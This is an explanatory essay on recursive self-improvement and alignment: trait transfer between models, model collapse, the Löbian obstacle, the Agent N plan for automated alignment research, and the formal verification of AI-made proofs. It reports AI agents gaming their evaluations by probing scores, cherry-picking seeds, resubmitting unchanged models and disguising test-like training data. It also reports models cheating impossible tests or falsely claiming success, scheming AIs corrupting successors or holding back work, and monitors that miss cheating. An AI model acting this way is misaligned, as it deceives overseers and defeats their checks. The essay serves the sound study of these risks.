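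Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student that copies the model's numbers learns much the same shift. When adding the shift for an animal directly had no effect, the preference for that animal did not transfer either. This mechanism explains simple preferences well, but Dubiński and colleagues found that a single shift reproduced only a narrower version of the letter-counting skill.

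Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's offers less protection than the first results suggested. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many small models. When teacher and student shared a base, 97% of students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control student did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, those with the same base had no consistent advantage. Removing animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the transfer, so part of the signal was easier to find in this case.

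A teacher model can pass traits to a student without writing any of its training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed from teacher to student even when the teacher only scored text that the student had written. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals without a teacher, by choosing which random numbers to leave out of training. An older model that only selects its successor's training data might therefore pass on traits too.

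*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. The trait dropped sharply at the first step and then faded more slowly. Each generation kept about 86% of the previous one's behaviour up to the fifth, and about 93% after that, so the tenth still had about 38% of the first student's level (0.86⁴ × 0.93⁵). A measurement of the models' internal activity fell less, to about 77%, so anyone who watched only behaviour would have overestimated how much of the trait was gone. Ten generations were too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

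### Repeated training on model output

Abilities can fade in the same way. Suppose an unusual expression appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing and the successor learns from nothing else, the expression is permanently lost. Rare knowledge disappears first, and each generation has a narrower range of abilities than the last.

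In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when models are trained on earlier models' output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

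Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* how much depends on keeping old data. In their mathematical model, a company that replaces its whole data set each time adds the same amount of error at every generation, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. If the company instead adds new data to the old, the total is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6,

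or about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however long the chain.

Selecting among the older model's outputs also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) prevented the decline by discarding wrong outputs or keeping the best of several attempts. The evaluator that makes the selection adds information that the raw outputs lack, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. AI companies keep human text in their training data and select heavily from model outputs, so a general collapse looks avoidable. These remedies protect quality but may not stop misalignment from being passed on, because an evaluator that checks only whether answers are correct will accept correct answers from a misaligned model.

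### A machine that demands proof

Could a system avoid passing on faults by building only successors that it had proved to be better? Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, the theoretical forerunner of the Darwin Gödel Machine, works this way. It has a complete formal description of its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its surroundings and the goal it should pursue. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine replaces its code only after it has proved that

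expected value of switching now > expected value of continuing to search.

The proof must show that switching now beats waiting, even counting any better rewrites the search might find later. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. But the guarantee is only as good as the formal description of the world and of what "better" means, and the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Nobody can write down such a description for a language model.

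A deeper problem appears when the successor also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted an agent that could approve a successor of the same design, which could then approve its own successor, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would have little need for a successor. Instead, it has to argue in general that the successor will do only what the successor can prove safe, that whatever the successor can prove is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore be safe. Since both use the same system of proof, assuming that whatever the successor can prove is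 true amounts to the agent assuming the same about its own proofs.

That sounds harmless, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove it. Suppose a system could. Take any claim, such as "this bridge is safe", and construct a sentence L that reads: "If L can be proved, this bridge is safe." Any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can express sentences that refer to themselves in this way. The system can now reason as follows:

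1. Suppose L can be proved. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L can be proved.
2. L says that if it can be proved, the bridge is safe. Combining L with step 1 gives a proof that the bridge is safe.
3. Whatever the system can prove is true, so the bridge is safe.
4. The system has now shown that if L can be proved, the bridge is safe. That is exactly what L says, so the system has proved L.
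5. L can therefore be proved, and by step 4 the bridge is safe.

An agent that trusted its own proofs in general could prove any action safe, so its approval of a successor would be worthless. It could prove that a bridge is safe when nobody has looked at the bridge, and the same argument would prove that the bridge is unsafe, or that 0 = 1.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to build a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, because a stronger system can consistently assume that everything a weaker one proves is true. But each generation must then be weaker than the one before, so a chain that starts with ten levels of trust ends after ten steps. Von Neumann's machines below the minimum complexity degenerated in a similar way, though here only the ability to prove things declines, and a successor might still be faster or know more.

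Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a version in which all the agents use the same system, with an unspecified number representing the steps that remain. Each agent can guarantee its successor's actions for one step fewer than its own. This avoids the visible decline, but the guarantee still covers only a limited future.

An agent could instead check each of its successor's proofs. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because an agent that has checked a particular proof can accept its conclusion without trusting proofs in general. But the successor would have to wait for its predecessor to check the relevant proof before doing anything important.

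Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with almost perfect accuracy, but gave no practical way to calculate them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer could run in principle and that comes to trust its own future judgements. The method needs too much computing power to be practical, and its main guarantees hold only in the long run.

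### Whether this matters for trained networks

AI companies rely on tests to judge whether a new language model is safe, and none asks its predecessor for a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out trust based on tests, just as it doesn't rule out a mathematician trusting a colleague, so it is unlikely to prevent trained networks from building a chain of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used proof-based agents as a simplified model in which they could state exactly what it means to trust a successor.

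Part of the difficulty remains even without the logic. A company wants to rely on a successor in situations that nobody has examined, so it needs a general reason to trust the successor's judgement. If an older model approves a new one because the two reason alike, the approval is no evidence against errors they share. Tests are better evidence because they can show that both models are wrong, but they cover only a sample of situations. If a model passes 10,000 random tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses. Tests also won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

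### Whether faults compound or disappear

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes two ways a fully automated chain might go. The rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next, until people lose control. Or the models could be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not reached, and they might also be wise enough to stop if they found none.

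A simple equation shows what decides between these. Let x(n) be how often the nth generation misbehaves in some way, h the proportion of that misbehaviour that its successor inherits after all training and checks, and u the amount that each generation adds. Then

x(n+1) = h·x(n) + u.

If h is below 1, misbehaviour levels off at u/(1 − h), where u is the amount each generation adds. This limit is twice u at h = 0.5 and about 14 times u at h = 0.93, the later rate in the ten-generation experiment. If h is 1.1, a chain that starts with no misbehaviour reaches 57 times u after 20 generations and keeps rising.

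The experiments include examples on both sides of 1. The hidden trait faded over ten generations, and in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues the students never fully matched their teachers. But in Google DeepMind's tests, students blackmailed more often than the models that had written their training answers. Unlike a fondness for owls, some faults in practice also raise a model's score. Suppose 1% of candidate designs have a fault that makes them twice as likely to pass the evaluator, and that the survivors' successors inherit. The odds that a design has the fault double each generation, from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven generations, when 56% of designs have it. So harmless quirks will probably fade, while faults that help designs pass the evaluator will spread.

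Better models could lower h by finding faults that people miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies a hidden trait from the changes in a student's weights, without using the data that caused them. A capable model might develop much stronger tools of this kind. But the hopeful outcome requires models to get better at finding faults faster than the faults become harder to find. The model searching for faults also comes from the same chain, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Checks from outside the chain, such as human-written data, older tests and models with a different base, would make the hopeful outcome more likely. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to see whether the chain is heading toward that outcome.

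The faults discussed so far are accidental, but Ord points out that recursive self-improvement could also let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every later one. Such an AI would be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. It could choose a fault that the tests would miss and teach each successor to pass it on, so the fault might not fade as an accidental trait does. The people checking the chain would have to catch every attempt, because one success would be enough. If they discovered the fault later, they could restart from an earlier model, but they would first have to work out which generation was the last without it. Corrupted models might have produced the records and tests they would use to do that.

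## Giving alignment research to the intermediate systems

Checking each new model for faults passed on by an earlier one takes a great deal of research, and the faster new models arrive, the less time people have for it. One way to keep up is automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on aligning AI systems. Conitzer describes it as a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the leading AI companies. An intermediate intelligence would then help shape its successor's aims as well as its abilities.

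### The Agent N plan

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last:

1. People build Agent 0 and confirm that it is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 join human researchers in working out how to align Agent 1.
3. Together they write an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
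4. If the probability is high enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, and copies of it help to align and assess Agent 2.

The same steps lead from any Agent N to Agent N+1. The estimated probability that an agent is not scheming has to be calibrated, meaning that if many agents received an estimate of 99%, about 99 in 100 of them would not be scheming. Nobody can check this by counting, because a company will build only a few such agents and a scheming one would try to look safe. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on the reasoning behind it. The assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research, because the assessment of Agent N+2 will depend on that research.

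People do less of the work as the agents improve. Early on, agents write code, run experiments and watch other models for bad behaviour, while people choose the goals and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents propose new lines of research, invent new measures and draft the safety assessments. By then the human researchers mostly allocate resources to projects and read the results.

### Why supporters expect it to work

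Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for this approach in 2022. He said that people can solve only a small part of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that part. But they could start with a system that was about as good at alignment research as the best human experts and aligned well enough for that one job. It would not need open internet access or the ability to act in the world. A company could run many copies at high speed, so with enough money and chips it could do research that now has to wait for scarce experts. Leike also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could ask for a hundred or a million ideas and keep the best.

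In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI system that does alignment research as well as top experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher and use its help, and if they couldn't, they might still be able to build the researcher. Kelly gave the same kind of reason for building intermediate minds.

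Supporters also rely on the argument for small steps, since Agent N only has to align the next agent. They also doubt that people working alone would have enough time. Carlsmith expects people to fall behind if AI systems speed up work on capabilities while safety still depends on slow and scarce human labour.

The main drawback Leike saw was that a system that can do experimental alignment research can probably also do ordinary machine learning research, because most of the daily work is similar. By the time it makes a real difference to alignment, it may already be speeding up the development of more capable models.

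OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to pursue the plan, but the team broke up within a year. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he took part in the first large test of the idea.

### Nine agents with a measurable goal

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes that test. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open research problem, finding better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and were scored on the performance gap recovered. The strong and weak models were both small ones from the Qwen family, and their main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

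Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace and a forum for sharing results. The researchers gave each one a vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal activity. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. A fixed sequence of steps also held them back. Agents left to organise their own work ran small experiments first and started long training runs only when an idea looked promising.

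One method treats the teacher's label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's own estimate. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B and is right about 70% of the time on such questions. By Bayes' rule, the weight for A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that A is better is then 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and the strong model trains on that probability instead of the teacher's label.

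Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They think the strong model's predictions on the new data were too weak to correct the labels. In the example, if the strong model gave A only a 52% probability, the result would be 32%, and the student would mostly follow the teacher. They tried only one simple way of getting those predictions, so a better version might still work.

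The 97% figure overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so learn about the test while they worked. Some changed one uncertain answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was right. Others trained with many random seeds and kept whichever result happened to score best. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to learn from the teacher whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs to find out. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

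Tests on new kinds of data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where it recovered about twice as much as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. So the agents had found at least one method of some general use, though they tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

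### Repairing known faults

The 2026 follow-up was closer to the work of making a model safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that already have public tests, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small model. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

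Each test's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 43%, while one that closes 60% on all three gets 60%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall. Penalising uneven results matters because when agents worked on a single test, their improvements did not carry over to others.

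Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions. Before each run, another copy of Claude read the code to enforce these rules. The agent also had to explain its method in a short paper first, so that it could not invent a justification after seeing the result. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

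The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held up on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in longer conversations that an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. The contest was uneven because people could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's comparison of the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for people makes the gap look larger than it is, because the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents'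 best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs started without them. This suggests that experts add little when proposing fixes for a known fault. People may still be needed earlier on, since in this study they chose the faults, built or selected the tests and set the rules.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only the first part of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults together, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was working specifically to raise that score, while Anthropic's full training had to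 deal with many other problems. The difference in capability was also small, 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index.

### Three ways this approach can fail

Chen and colleagues name three ways the approach could go wrong. The most basic is that some faults have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. The agents then have no score to raise. Very rare faults cause a similar problem. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, an agent would need a million conversations to see about ten cases, and another million for every fix it tried.

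Alignment could also improve more slowly than capability if its fixes take longer to test. One chip can complete 336 half-hour attempts in a week, but only two if a fault appears only after an agent has worked on a project for three days. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which fixes will work, so that agents use the long runs to test the most promising ones.

The remaining danger is that the automated researcher cheats on its own evaluation. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents disguised training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts for its fault.

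The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so it may share the agents' blind spots. The 2.4% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

### How honest agents can mislead

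A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the plan, and a sincere search might find no way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues focus instead on a third case, in which nobody is scheming and the research looks convincing but reaches the wrong conclusion. People who find no solution at least know they have failed, whereas in this third case they would release a dangerous agent believing it was safe.

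The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a test, has a clear standard of success on which experts agree, while a fuzzy task does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because people misjudge them in a consistent direction, as when most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

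Physicists corrected that mistake through further experiments. Alignment researchers cannot safely run the equivalent experiment, which would be to give a possibly scheming agent real power and see what it did. They have to judge the agent from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. That judgment is fuzzy, and a mistake may come to light only after the agent has done serious harm.

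Combining the evidence is also a fuzzy task. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, together they favour safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.0004%.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on one theory of how such agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every study as easily as a safe one. The evidence then favours safety by only about 10 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the first estimate. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would not lower that figure. The overall assessment would be badly overconfident even if each study were sound in itself.

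Such links between studies can be hard to find and can change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to interfere with its own training, all the studies that assumed it could not do so would fail at the same time.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AI agents may be harder to catch:

- Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. Suppose an agent used to make 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and after training makes 10 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones. A reviewer who catches only the obvious kind sees a great improvement, although more errors now get through.
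- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under examination what is going on.
- Copies of one agent share the same weights and training, so their errors are more alike than those of a group of people.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Current models already make their work look more successful than it is. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People can usually catch this because the code doesn't work, but they have no such sign when a model is overconfident about what an experiment shows.

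One possible answer is to train agents on tasks people can judge and hope the skill carries over to fuzzy ones. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training as the research problem for its agents partly for this reason. If the agents found a method that worked in every field, Anthropic could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't confirm the skill has carried over unless they can judge the fuzzy task itself. Debate and similar methods might help people judge it, but the existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on each other.

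Carlsmith is more hopeful, because companies face similar problems in automating any difficult science and have strong commercial reasons to solve them. He also suggests using agents first for alignment research that experiments can check, including research on better ways to evaluate the work that experiments can't check. He accepts that the comparison with other sciences has limits. A company can restart an ordinary training run that an error has ruined, but it might not get a second chance after an error in a safety assessment.

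### If people hand over everything

Conitzer makes the more basic objection that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms, though he thinks some help from AI is a good idea. People's last piece of alignment work would be to create the system that carried on without them. That work would settle whether the whole arrangement was aligned with humanity, so people would still have to solve the alignment problem for that system before seeing what it would do.

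Conitzer doubts that intermediate systems could do alignment research well. Researchers disagree about what would happen if recursive self-improvement took off. In the past two years, leading models have developed new kinds of safety failure, and he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them. People noticed those failures because they were still involved. If a company is going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he considers automated alignment research better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

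Carlsmith would answer that people can automate the research without giving up control of it. Agents could do all the work while people watched the results and stepped in when something looked wrong, and this oversight would not necessarily slow the research down. Conitzer questions this kind of arrangement by asking whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a computer program that labels the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple programs on a familiar question, so people may find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system that vouches for an even more capable one.

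Conitzer's argument is most convincing when the handover is complete and permanent. If people can still stop and retrain the agents, they have not yet done their last alignment work. A system with minor faults might also find and correct them, so its initial faults would not determine the outcome. That requires faults to shrink from one generation to the next, and nobody has shown that they would.

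### Whether the helper is already dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan at an earlier stage. They think any system able to solve alignment for superintelligence would be too capable for people to use safely.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also questions whether good behaviour in training is much evidence of what a system will do later. It argues that just as a program that predicts birds does not become a bird, a system trained to seem friendly may not be friendly once it has invented new technology and gained new options.

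The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems will be good enough to help before they are capable enough to be dangerous. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because it would eventually need to align its own successors. If so, the useful ability arrives no later than the dangerous one, but the two might arrive together, which would leave no safe period. The number of copies also matters, because one system at the level of a human expert might be fairly safe, while thousands of copies that think much faster than people could have abilities that no human team has.

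Carlsmith considers getting useful research even from systems that are scheming, though he finds the idea "quite scary". People would have to judge the research almost entirely on its content, which is hard because how convincing something is can depend on who produced it. Police may believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one so detailed, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. A scheming system could also hold back its best work.

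Critics think the book overstates the certainty of its case. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI systems might take over, but rejects the idea that this is more than 98% likely. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) finds that the book's argument depends on unresolved questions.

The experiments at Anthropic do not settle this dispute either. They show that systems people can still monitor can do some useful alignment research, so at least some help can come before a dangerous system does. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about solving the whole problem, which is much harder than repairing ten known faults. Carlsmith thinks that even if there is no safe period, automated research could still produce evidence of the danger, which might persuade people to stop or to enhance human researchers instead.

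### Which work people can hand over now

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. For the kind that is easiest to judge, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory fits the data. They have few ways to judge conceptual research, such as philosophy, except by thinking about it. Alignment includes all three kinds, and both of Anthropic's experiments were of the kind that is easiest to judge.

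| Part of the work | Evidence that AI agents can take it over |
|---|---|
| Running experiments to raise a fixed score | Good, if the final test uses data the agents could not reach |
| Finding fixes for faults that already have tests | Good for small models, with one short trial on a large one |
| Watching other agents for cheating | Partial, since nobody knows how much the monitor missed |
| Choosing which faults to study and how to measure them | None from these experiments, because people did it |
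| Discovering faults that nobody has a test for | None from these experiments |
| Deciding whether the next model is safe | None from these experiments |

People can therefore hand over much of the work in the first two rows, as long as they keep control of the tests. Choosing good tests then becomes the main limit on progress, as Wen and colleagues conclude from their results. If agents chose the tests too, a flaw in one test would affect all later research that relied on it.

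The Agent N plan depends most on the last row, because each new agent starts work based on a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to get evidence about this kind of judgement. Researchers could give agents the notes from a real project that finished after the agents' training data ended, then compare the agents' conclusions with the project's findings. They could also ask non-experts to supervise agents on questions that experts can answer, and see which methods help the non-experts catch mistakes. In a third test, one team would have agents hide errors in a large collection of research papers while another team, with its own agents, tried to find them.

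## What people can check in a mind they do not understand

Somebody has to decide whether each new model is safe, even if nobody understands how it works, but people can still know useful things about it. An engineer understands a chess program if she can explain why it prefers one move to another, and she can predict it if she can tell in advance what it will do. She can also verify a particular property of the program without understanding or predicting it. For example, she can ensure that it never plays an illegal move by adding a short routine that checks each move against the rules and blocks any that break them, however the program chose them.

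### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

The programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves. If they could, they could play as well as it does. But they can still predict how it will do against people. The best programs are rated 820 points above people, so they should score more than 99% against them.

This prediction depends on knowing the program's goal and how to check whether the program met it. The programmers chose winning as the goal, and the rules define checkmate so exactly that a beginner can confirm it. Knowing only that the program is strong would not be enough to predict the result, because the same program with its goal reversed would search just as deeply for ways to lose.

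The prediction also leaves out how the program wins. A spectator who has bet on the program doesn't care whether it sacrifices its queen, but a manager who asks an AI system to cut costs cares a great deal about how it does so, even if she is just as sure that costs will fall.

A long record of wins may not include the situation that matters. KataGo plays Go better than any person. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a rival program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. The rival won more than 97% of their games, although human amateurs could beat the rival. KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 games out of 15.

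### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have gone furthest in relying on verification without understanding. Kelly noted that some proofs are so complex that only computers can rigorously check every step, and that not all mathematicians accept them as proofs. He expected people to need new skills to judge when to trust such results. The problem has since become common. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians who advise on AI, points out that authors have traditionally had to understand and verify their own arguments, but AI systems now produce arguments that the people prompting them may not be able to follow.

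The proof checker Lean lets people accept such an argument without trusting its author. Its core, called the kernel, is a fairly small program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, regardless of the proof's overall strategy. Lean's kernel has had at least one serious bug, but a small program that people wrote is much easier to inspect than a huge proof.

In October 2026, the company Axiom released a computer-checked version of the longest proof in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which fall into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long.

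According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction rewrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean. Checking the proof this way exposed many small slips and 34 noteworthy problems that were still in the published record after decades of expert reading. One of the 34 was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof takes a different route.

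In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithms have an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so for any c above zero, they take fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

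*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The paper's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, which gave up some of the algorithm's speed for clarity. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler proof.

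Experts worked through a third result before most people had heard of it. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much less data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one to answer yes-or-no questions about random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it using an unreleased Anthropic model and shared the proof with four researchers. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organised the proof into four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, again accepting weaker bounds for clarity. They used Anthropic's public models while working to understand it.

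Scott Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of the conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis. He believed the proof because Lean had checked it and other experts had understood it (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

People might treat an AI design the same way. Once they knew a design worked, they could look for a simpler version they understood, though one may not exist, and accept some loss of performance. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years. She found a "crazy recursive construction" in a paper she thought nobody could read without AI help.

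### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof proves its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

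The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof would still have worked if a mistake had made the statement weaker than intended.

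Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. Someone who studies the written version may therefore learn an argument that Lean never checked.

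DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that large numbers of unread proofs waste the limited attention this takes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

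These objections are mainly about what mathematicians want from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, who also want proofs to give insight, concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Someone deciding whether to run a new AI system mostly needs to know whether a claim about it is true, and a checked proof would be excellent evidence even if nobody had read it. Not understanding the proof would matter more if conditions changed. An engineer who knows why a bridge holds 40 tonnes can work out whether it will hold 50, but someone with only a certificate for 40 can't.

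### Why "safe" is harder to check than a theorem

Unlike a theorem, "safe" and "aligned" have no exact statement. To prove that a system never causes serious harm, people would need formal definitions of harm, of what counts as causing it, and of the world in which the system acts. The classification needed thousands of lines to define objects that mathematicians had agreed on for decades. People agree less about harm, and if the definition left out one kind, a system that caused it could still be proved safe.

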